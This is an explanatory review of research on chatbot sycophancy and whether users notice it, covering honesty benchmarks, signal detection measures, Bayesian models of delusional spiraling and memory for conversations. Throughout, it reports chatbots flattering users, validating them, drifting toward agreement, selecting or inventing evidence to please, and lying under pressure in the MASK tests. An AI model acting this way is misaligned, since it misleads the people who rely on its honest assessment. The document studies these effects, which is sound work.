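# How users judge whether a chatbot is honest, and whether they notice growing agreement in long conversations

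## What honesty and sycophancy mean in a chatbot, and what counts as noticing

A chatbot is a computer program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, systems that learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. People use them to look up facts, get feedback on their work and talk through quarrels. They have to decide how far to believe each reply, usually with little evidence beyond the conversation itself. Researchers have found that chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Whether users can spot it depends a good deal on how sycophancy and noticing are defined.

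### Honesty, accuracy and sycophancy

A chatbot is honest when it says what its evidence supports, whether or not the user will like it. It is accurate when what it says is true. Suppose a chatbot's training data ends in the summer, a runner breaks the marathon record in the autumn, and a user then asks who holds the record. If the chatbot names the old record-holder, its answer is honest but inaccurate, because its evidence is out of date.

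Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the merits warrant. A sycophantic chatbot can still be right. For example, a user says she is fairly sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the chatbot correctly agrees. If it would also have agreed had she said Sydney, it was following her opinion rather than the facts. Sycophancy is therefore a pattern across a chatbot's answers, and it can be present even when no single answer is wrong. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, similarly distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, a chatbot's invention of facts. They define a sycophantic reply by its orientation toward pleasing the user, whether or not it is accurate.

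Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested honesty separately from accuracy. They gave each model tasks that created a reason to lie about some fact, such as writing a press statement. Then they asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and counted a lie when the statement contradicted that belief. They scored accuracy by whether the belief was true. Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models may score differently, but these results show that a more accurate model isn't necessarily more honest.

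The test requires knowing what the model "believes", which is not always possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no working definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Defining honesty in terms of evidence avoids part of that problem, but someone still has to judge what the evidence supports.

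### Factual sycophancy, social sycophancy and drift

Factual sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim that can be shown to be false, or dropping a correct answer under pressure. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical case in which the user makes a false claim, the chatbot corrects it, and the chatbot then accepts in its next reply that the user was right. Checking the replies against an answer key shows whether this happened. SycEval, a test that challenges a model's answers with rebuttals, calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", and only the first is clearly an error.

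Social sycophancy means affirming a user's actions, feelings or self-image beyond what they merit, and there is no correct answer to check it against. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. On open-ended requests for advice, the 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. Some validation is kind and appropriate, so the human rate is a point of comparison, not an ideal.

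A chatbot can be socially sycophantic while disagreeing with the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot assuring a user that she did nothing wrong after she writes that she thinks she did. The reply contradicts her stated belief, but it is sycophantic because it tells her what she hoped to hear.

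Both kinds can be constant or can grow. A constantly sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side from the first message to the last. Agreeable drift is a rise in sycophancy over one conversation or across many. If a chatbot drifts, the user can compare its later replies with its franker early ones, which isn't possible when the sycophancy is constant. But each step of the drift may be tiny. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes models that soften a correct assessment turn by turn without any one reply amounting to a reversal.

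### One label for several behaviours

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and classified the behaviours in them by whether the reply responds to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (traits or emotions). They also separated explicit behaviours, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit ones, which work through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers covered each combination; a paper could cover several.

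| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the research concerns chatbots that openly give in to the user on a matter of fact. Only one paper covers implicit flattery of a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

This matters when comparing results. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, but ELEPHANT, which measures validation and the acceptance of a user's framing, ranked Gemini as the least. Both results can be right, because a model can hold firm on arithmetic and still side with everyone who describes a quarrel. A user who has only seen it hold firm may wrongly trust its view of the quarrel.

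Experts do not agree on the boundaries either. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The group's average ratings had a reliability of 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18. Explicit behaviours toward the person, such as unwarranted praise, averaged 1.15, while implicit ones, such as softened feedback, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. If specialists reading a written description hardly count softened feedback as sycophancy, users are unlikely to pick it out during a conversation.

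### Where the agreement comes from

Developers train a model first on large amounts of text, then on example conversations, and often then on people's choices between replies. This last stage makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply people chose, so it can strengthen agreement if people tend to choose replies that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism but calls the earlier evidence for it mostly observational.

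In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that training on preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. A later study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt that. It examined three fairly small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Each model was trained on example conversations and then on preferences. On all three benchmarks, its sycophancy score after the first of these stages was at least 92% of its score after the second. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Large commercial models may differ, but outsiders cannot inspect their intermediate stages to check. Still, user approval looks like one source of sycophancy among several.

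### The reply the user never sees

Suppose a man describes an argument with his sister, and the chatbot tells him he was right to walk out. An honest chatbot that had weighed the story might say this, but so might one that sides with whoever is typing. He would need to compare this reply with the one his sister would have received if she had told her version, which he never sees.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot sides with whoever is asking by giving it both sides of the same dispute. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from an internet forum where readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same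 idea to 60 disputes about issues such as overhanging trees, inheritance and loans, each written twice from the same facts.

Users can look up the answer to a factual question, but often not to a personal one. Du and colleagues point out that human flattery often has an audience, such as coworkers in a meeting, who may see through it and ridicule it. A conversation with a chatbot is normally private, so nobody else is there to notice the flattery.

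Experimenters get around the problem by deciding in advance how the chatbot will behave. A model writes each reply from its context, which is all the text it receives beforehand, including earlier turns and, in some products, stored facts about the user. The context usually starts with a system prompt, hidden instructions that set the model's behaviour. An experimenter can change the system prompt to give one participant a sycophantic chatbot and another a franker one, and so knows which kind each participant is judging.

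### Noticing, measured properly

Noticing means telling sycophantic replies from non-sycophantic ones better than chance. Suspicion alone does not count, because someone who distrusts every chatbot will flag them all, sycophantic or not.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Call it a hit when a user flags a sycophantic conversation, and a false alarm when a user flags a non-sycophantic one. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic, sensitivity is

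d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the user cannot tell the two kinds apart at all.

Suppose users flag 60% of sycophantic conversations and 50% of non-sycophantic ones. Then z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is about 0.25, which means they can barely tell the two kinds apart. With equal numbers of each kind, only 55% of their judgments are right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 60% figure alone would overstate how well they notice sycophancy. A more cautious group might flag 30% of sycophantic conversations and 5% of the others. This group catches half as many sycophantic conversations but tells the two kinds apart better, with a d′ of about 1.1.

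The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures how reluctant users are to raise an alarm. It is about −0.13 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. Making users warier of all chatbots lowers c but may leave d′ unchanged. They would then flag more sycophancy without being any better at recognising it.

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an average d′ of 1.08 for people marking biased wording in text, which it describes as limited but above chance. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses d′ for people telling AI teammates from human ones, and excludes "Not sure" answers from the calculation. That is defensible, but a study of sycophancy that did the same would need to report how many users were unsure, because being unsure may be the most common state.

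A d′ also depends on which two chatbots are compared, because a smaller difference in sycophancy is harder for users to detect. In their 2025 live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared opposite extremes by telling the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other version to treat them as unjustified. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of students debugging code, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that had no extra instructions. A chatbot without such instructions can still be sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for a version told to be objective and 89.5% for a strongly sycophantic one.

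### Weaker measures in use

The chatbot experiments often rely on measures that are easier to collect, especially trust ratings. One widely used questionnaire has people score a chatbot from 0 to 7 on moral trust (whether it is truthful and has integrity) and performance trust (whether it is dependable and capable). But the chatbot's manner affects these scores. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, Naveed and Fain's objective version was accurate on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version. Human participants in their studies nevertheless trusted the objective version less. A low trust rating therefore doesn't by itself show that someone has noticed a fault in the chatbot.

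Perceived objectivity, a user's rating of how unbiased the chatbot seemed, is a more relevant measure. Studies often measure it with a single question. But users who believe they were right will see no bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. In the live-chat experiment, participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic chatbot as for the other one.

Ratings can also shift for reasons unrelated to users' ability to tell sycophantic chatbots from others. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, in which the hypotheses and analysis plan were recorded before data collection. A label warning of sycophancy lowered perceived objectivity by a Cohen's d of 0.11, meaning that the group averages differed by 0.11 standard deviations. By the usual convention,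 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.11, a random participant who saw no label would rate objectivity higher than a random participant who saw one only about 53% of the time. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment could not measure whether the label also made people distrust chatbots that weren't sycophantic. The lower ratings could therefore reflect either better detection of sycophancy or general wariness.

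Another approach is to let people use two chatbots and ask whether they noticed a difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 7 of 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, 5 described some other difference, and 12 reported none. Nobody used two identical chatbots, so the number who would have reported a difference anyway is unknown. The question can also miss people who noticed a change in the replies but didn't attribute it to the chatbot. Some students thought the replies differed because of how they had phrased their own messages.

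Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people read other people's conversations with a chatbot and rate the chatbot on items such as whether it showed excessive flattery. Readers gave higher scores to chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, so they could detect the behaviour. But they were reading about someone else's problem, and the flattery was aimed at that person.

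Influence is the change in a user's beliefs, confidence or intentions after a conversation. It is separate from noticing sycophancy, because a user can recognise flattery and still become more confident, or miss it and not change her mind.

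## Theory: why agreement is mistaken for evidence

### Honesty as the default

People usually believe what others tell them without asking themselves whether they should. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Levine treats this as a sensible habit, since conversation would hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time. In his theory, listeners presume honesty and don't even think of deception until something makes them suspicious, so they are easy to fool. Suspicion doesn't fully remove the habit. In a 1990 experiment, Levine and a colleague deliberately made some participants suspicious, and they still leaned toward belief.

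People are also poor at spotting lies when they try. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. They mistook the other 39% of truths for lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, where 0 means no ability to tell lies from truths.

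People may do even worse in ordinary life, because the experimenters had asked these judges to look for lies. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary from the truth-default perspective, people who have not been asked to do so detect almost no lies as they happen. Experiments also tend to use equal numbers of lies and truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. If only one statement in ten were a lie, judges with the hit rates above would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Believing everyone therefore works well when most speakers are honest, but less well with a chatbot that approves of most things.

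A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, treats people as Bayesian reasoners who weigh whatever information they have (Levine and Street, *Lie–truth judgments*). When they have no useful cues, they make an "educated guess" based on the fact that most communication is honest (Stel and van Dijk, 2021, *Response*). Both theories predict that people will usually believe a chatbot. But under the adaptive account, a user who learns how often chatbots flatter should adjust her guess, whereas under truth-default theory she must first think to ask whether the chatbot is honest.

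### What could make a user suspicious

People can become suspicious of each other when they notice an obvious motive to lie or a shifty manner, hear a statement they know to be false, or get a warning from someone else. Users encounter few of these cues with a chatbot.

People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). Users can't look for this in a chatbot, but its prose usually gives an impression of competence. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), so fluent writing is likely to lower their guard. Manner is a bad guide to honesty even with humans. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) advises interviewers to ignore it, because confident and friendly people are not always honest, and to judge what the person says against everything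 else known about the situation.

That advice is hard to follow with a chatbot, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. When a user does have an opinion, a sycophantic reply matches it, so the reply will seem right if she checks it against her own beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong.

The motives behind a chatbot's praise are also hard to see. In *When to believe lies*, an IAI essay for general readers, Levine explains that people don't start thinking about dishonesty until they notice a possible motive or something else triggers the thought. A man whose brother-in-law praises his business plan may remember that the brother-in-law is hoping for a job. A chatbot has no such stake in the plan. Its developer may want to keep the man as a customer, but nothing in the reply reminds him of that.

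Outside warnings still work in principle, and researchers have tested them on chatbot users. A user may also catch a contradiction by asking the same question twice or by giving the chatbot both sides of a dispute. These triggers don't arise on their own in a conversation, so someone has to give the warning or make the comparison.

Lie-detection research applies only partly to chatbots. As *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out, most definitions count a false statement as a lie only if the speaker intends to deceive. A sycophantic chatbot may not intend to deceive, and its statements may all be true, so the 54% figure doesn't predict how well people detect sycophancy. The research does suggest that users are unlikely to start checking an agreeable reply without being prompted.

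### What an approval is worth

Suppose a user has an idea that she considers as likely to be right as wrong, and a chatbot approves of it. How much more confident should she be? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the answer:

odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if the idea is right ÷ chance of approval if it is wrong)

Suppose a user thinks her idea is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the chatbot approves 90% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. When it approves hers, her odds of being right rise from 1 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. If the chatbot actually approves 80% of wrong ideas, the odds should rise only to 1.125, or 53%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is far too confident because she underestimates how often the chatbot approves wrong ideas.

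Repetition makes this much worse. Suppose she mentions the idea in five conversations, gets five approvals and treats them as independent. With the approval rates she assumes, the odds are now 4.5⁵, about 1,845 to 1, so she is more than 99.9% sure. With the true rates, they are 1.125⁵, about 1.8 to 1, or 64%. Even 64% may be too high, since the same chatbot may approve for the same reason each time. If its first reply determines the other four, those four add no evidence, and she should still be at 53%.

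She learns little about the chatbot from five approvals, because a good idea would have earned them from either a frank chatbot or a sycophantic one. Suppose she starts by thinking the two kinds equally likely, and that a frank chatbot approves 20% of wrong ideas and a sycophantic one 80%. After five approvals, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the chatbot is sycophantic has risen only from 50% to 61%, and the chance that her idea is right is 78%.

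Agreement can also make a source look more reliable. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* models a Bayesian reader who is unsure of a news outlet's quality. She rates the outlet more highly when its reports match what she already expected. For example, she might be 80% sure of a claim and consult a source that is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. She expects a reliable source to agree with her 80% of the time and a coin toss to agree 50% of the time. If the source agrees, her estimate of the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to 62%, and her confidence in the claim rises from 80% to 92%.

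She may also consider a third possibility, that the source always repeats her own opinion. If she gives all three equal chances at the start and the source then agrees with her, the most likely explanation is now that it is repeating her opinion (43%), followed by its being reliable (35%). She interprets the same agreement differently only because she has considered that the source might be echoing her. According to truth-default theory, people seldom consider this unprompted.

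### A simulated user and a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens over a long conversation. Their user is a computer model that follows Bayes' rule exactly. She wants to know, say, whether a vaccine is safe. It is safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

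1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
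4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The "naïve" user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one view or the other, so she becomes 99% confident in the false view once she has heard 12 more reports for it than for the true one. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

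To find out whether the made-up evidence alone caused the spirals, Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every setting. The sycophantic chatbot caused more because it invented evidence that supported the user's opinion, which strengthened that opinion and led the chatbot to invent more evidence for it.

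The simulation paper cites SycEval for its estimate that sycophancy rates in leading models are around 50–70%. That estimate is probably too high for this purpose, because SycEval's overall rate of 58.2% includes cases in which a model changed a wrong answer to a right one. Only 14.7% of cases went from right to wrong. Neither number measures how often a chatbot chooses evidence to please the user. The simulation therefore shows how sycophancy could produce false certainty, but gives little indication of how many real users it affects.

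### Why the remedies only partly work

Chandra and colleagues tested whether it would help to stop the chatbot from making things up. Their "factual" sycophant can report only true evidence, but still picks the evidence that best supports the user's opinion. The naïve user spiralled less often with this chatbot, but still more often than with an impartial one. The table shows why, using the model's probabilities that the next report supports the false view.

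| Chatbot | User has just stated the false view | User has just stated the true view |
|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, true statements only | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so when the chatbot has two pieces to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. While the user is undecided, she states both views equally often, so the chatbot's selection favors neither on average. But a few misleading reports in a row can make her lean toward the false view, and then she states it more often. Once she is more than about 71% sure of it, the average report makes her more sure. She can reach that point after hearing three more reports for the false view than for the true one. Every report is true, but she doesn't know that the chatbot chose it to suit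 her.

The other remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This "informed" user knows that it can reply impartially or sycophantically, but not how often it does each. She uses its replies to infer both the truth about the vaccine and the sycophancy rate. She spirals much less often than the naïve user at every setting. But if the chatbot can invent evidence and 10–50% of its replies are sycophantic, she still spirals significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals become less common because she can tell from such constant agreement that the chatbot is sycophantic.

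The informed user spiralled more often with the factual sycophant than with the one that could invent evidence, so combining the remedies worked less well than informing the user alone. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts is harder to detect, and the table supports this. Suppose the user has come to believe the false view and keeps stating it. A fully sycophantic chatbot that is free to invent evidence will agree every time, which soon looks odd. The factual sycophant will support her view in 64% of its replies, while an impartial chatbot would support it in 60% if that view were true. She could hardly tell these apart in 100 rounds. Stating the opposite view would help, but she does this less often as she becomes surer.

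A user has good reason to give a chatbot's evidence more weight when she knows it is true. Suppose she begins undecided and the chatbot's first reply supports what she said. If she is naïve, her confidence rises from 50% to 60%. If she is informed, it rises to 58% when she knows that the chatbot reports only true evidence, but only to 53% when she knows that it may invent evidence.

Someone who knows the chatbot's strategy can still be misled. The paper compares this to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows all this and reasons correctly, yet convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

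The paper's title can exaggerate the danger to ideal reasoners, though. The naïve user calculates correctly, but she starts from a false assumption about the chatbot and never revises it. The informed user's assumptions are correct, which limits how often she can go wrong. By a standard result in probability, at most one conversation in 99 can make her 99% certain of the falsehood, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

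### A chatbot that chooses the examples

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the problem as one of sampling. A user trying to discover a pattern in the world forms a hypothesis, tells the chatbot about it, and gets an example back. If the chatbot draws its examples from the world, she will get closer to the truth as they accumulate. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses examples that fit her hypothesis, so if she thinks films are getting longer, it will give her films that ran long.

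She treats these examples as evidence about the world, and two things follow. Averaged over many users, beliefs don't move at all. In symbols, if p(h | d₀) is the probability of hypothesis h given what a user saw before the conversation, and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The averages match because the hypothesis a user shares comes from her own beliefs, so the examples are what those beliefs led her to expect. But each user becomes more certain. Suppose 100 users each start by giving the true hypothesis a 30% chance. After a long conversation, about 30 will be nearly certain of the truth and about 70 nearly certain of something false, so the group's average confidence in the truth will still be about 30%.

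None of this requires vanity or wishful thinking. The users only need to assume that the examples come from the world.

For the test, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original 1960 study, participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, then proposed other triples to work out the rule, which was any three increasing numbers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 6 of 29 participants identified the rule on their first attempt, and 21 did eventually. People tend to propose triples that fit the rule they already suspect. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, hears that it fits, and becomes more confident in a rule that is too narrow.

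In the new version the chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. The researchers recruited 557 people online. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, wrote down their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone started with 2-4-6. After that, the triples depended on which of five chatbot versions a participant used.

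| Version | How the chatbot chose the next triple | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even-number triples, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | As it liked, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

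People who saw random triples found the rule about five times as often as people with the default chatbot. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming one and by 56.8 with random triples. Most people who saw random triples still failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their guesses.

The gap between the random and default versions is large and unlikely to be chance, but that comparison was exploratory, not preregistered. The preregistered comparisons of discovery rates were weaker. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly, and the default version did only slightly worse than the disconfirming one (p = 0.043, one-sided). Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of participants in the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8%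 in the confirming group.

The default chatbot also may not have been sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have taken a participant's guess as a request for examples that fit the guess, which would be ordinary instruction-following. The agreeable version, which was instructed to praise, did no worse than the default. So the harm seems to have come from the choice of examples, and a user watching for compliments would have missed it.

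### Real users and other sources

Real people don't carry out Bayesian calculations, and they can look things up elsewhere. How much does this weaken the argument?

The known departures from Bayes' rule mostly strengthen the tendency to mistake agreement for evidence. Thaler (2020) asked people to estimate figures on political topics such as crime and immigration. Each person then saw a message claiming that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether the source was truthful. Participants considered their estimates as likely to be too high as too low, so under Bayes' rule the message gave them no reason to trust the source more or less. They still put more trust in messages that suited their politics. In Nieman Lab's *this study shows how people reason their way through echo chambers* (2021), a researcher named Oprea describes a similar result for pairs of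 people. Those with no independent way to judge the other person's accuracy gave more weight to someone who agreed with them.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carried their beliefs about an AI system from one task to the next. A user who has seen a chatbot get a tax deadline right may therefore trust it too much when it approves of their plan to leave a job.

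Other sources help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose Chandra and colleagues' naïve user, talking to the factual sycophant, also reads one impartial report after every reply, with the same weight as the chatbot's. The conversation then starts pushing her toward the falsehood only if she is already about 92% certain of it, up from about 71%. She is much safer, but someone who arrives already convinced can still be pushed further. People also have to decide which other sources to trust. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models people who judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning lead to large differences in whom they trust, and the resulting disagreements can be about as large when they see a wide range of sources as when they see only like-minded ones.

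A user may also look things up mainly when a reply surprises her. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on her topic as advertised. A well-informed chatbot would sometimes give bold answers, far from what she expected. If she checks every answer equally often, the company therefore does best by making a less reliable chatbot exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by moving some answers closer to her opinion than the evidence warrants, because she is less likely to check them. This happens even though no one in the model rewards agreement itself. Cheng and Reshidi are modeling incentives and don't claim that companies calculate this way.

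The most serious challenge comes from an experiment on actual decisions, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants faced choices from 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, the decisions of those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than the decisions of those who did not. Of 249 experts surveyed for the paper, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move people's decisions further apart.

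Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with their own Bayesian model, in which the chatbot has an honest estimate of the best choice and shifts it toward the user's leaning. A user who expects the shift subtracts it and recovers most of the information, so only sycophancy beyond what she expected can mislead her. Consistent with this, a second version of the chatbot, told to be more sycophantic, brought people no closer together, though it didn't push them apart either. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, perhaps because they knew what to expect, although frequent users may differ in other ways too. But discounting every reply like this only takes general wariness, and a user can do it without noticing sycophancy in any particular reply.

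The models differ on whether the user can correct for the slant. If a chatbot always overstates by a similar amount, she can learn to subtract it, as people do with a friend who calls every restaurant wonderful. If it leaves out whatever doesn't suit her, she can't correct for the omissions because she doesn't know what is missing. Real chatbots do some of both. The chatbot in the experiment still raised many opposing arguments (38% of the total), so participants had plenty to consider. If it had raised almost none, users would have had to discount what it said far more heavily, and even a Bayesian could not have recovered the arguments she never heard.

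## Psychology experiments on recall, attention and gradual change

A user can discount a chatbot's agreement only if she has some idea of how readily it agrees, and that idea goes out of date if the chatbot grows more agreeable as they talk. Suppose a woman spends an afternoon discussing a café she wants to open. Early on, the chatbot writes that the rent is too high for her expected sales and that she shouldn't sign the lease yet. Forty messages later, it calls the rent a stretch but manageable. To notice the drift, she has to remember the first assessment, compare it with the latest one, and realise that the chatbot has changed rather than the plan. Even if she remembers both assessments, she may find it hard to tell which has changed, because an honest chatbot also revises its assessment when it learns something new. If she has since found a cheaper supplier, the milder verdict may be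 fair.

Psychologists have studied these abilities for decades, mostly in experiments without chatbots.

### What people remember of a conversation

*Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) tested 60 young adults in groups of three. Two members of each group talked for five minutes about music, television or living in Nashville while the third played computer chess within earshot. They rotated until every pair had talked, producing 60 conversations of about 1,000 words each. The participants watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and were then unexpectedly asked to write down everything they could remember of each conversation, including who said what.

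The researchers divided each conversation into about 220 "idea units", the smallest pieces that carry their own meaning. On average, people recalled 30% of the units they had spoken, 23% of those their partner had said, and 12% of those they had overheard while playing chess. Even the best performer recalled only 44% of a conversation they had taken part in.

About 81% of what people did write down matched something in the conversation. Another 15% was commentary, such as what the writer had been thinking at the time, and only 4% was wrong. When people recalled something from their own conversations, they named the right speaker about 96% of the time.

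Memory like this can hide a gradual change. The researchers scored recall by gist, accepting "Oh that's dope" as a correct memory of "Oh damn". By the same standard, the café owner's memory that the chatbot "brought up the rent" is correct for both its early warning and its later, milder remark. The gist leaves out the differences in wording and emphasis between them. Since so little of what she remembers is false, nothing in her memory will contradict the latest reply.

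She may not remember the early warning. If she recalls the chatbot's replies as well as these listeners recalled what their partners said, she has about a 23% chance of remembering any particular point. Her chance of remembering the warning may be higher, since a warning about money is probably more memorable than a remark about a television show. People also recalled the earlier parts of a conversation better than the later parts, which would help her because a chatbot that drifts toward agreement is most frank near the beginning. But these conversations lasted five minutes, and the advantage may not hold in one that lasts an afternoon.

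Recall is poorer after a few days. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people remembered 5.6% of their own contributions and 2.6% of their partner's after three or four days. In *MEMCONS* (2023), Brown-Schmidt and three co-authors tested 21 pairs a week after a conversation. One person in each pair had written notes right after it. *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Somers, 2023) reports that the note-takers recalled 18% of the conversation and their partners 13%. The note-takers remembered 46% of what they had written down but only 9% of the rest, though part of that gap is probably because people write down what they find memorable. The notes didn't make recall more accurate, since both partners were already highly accurate.

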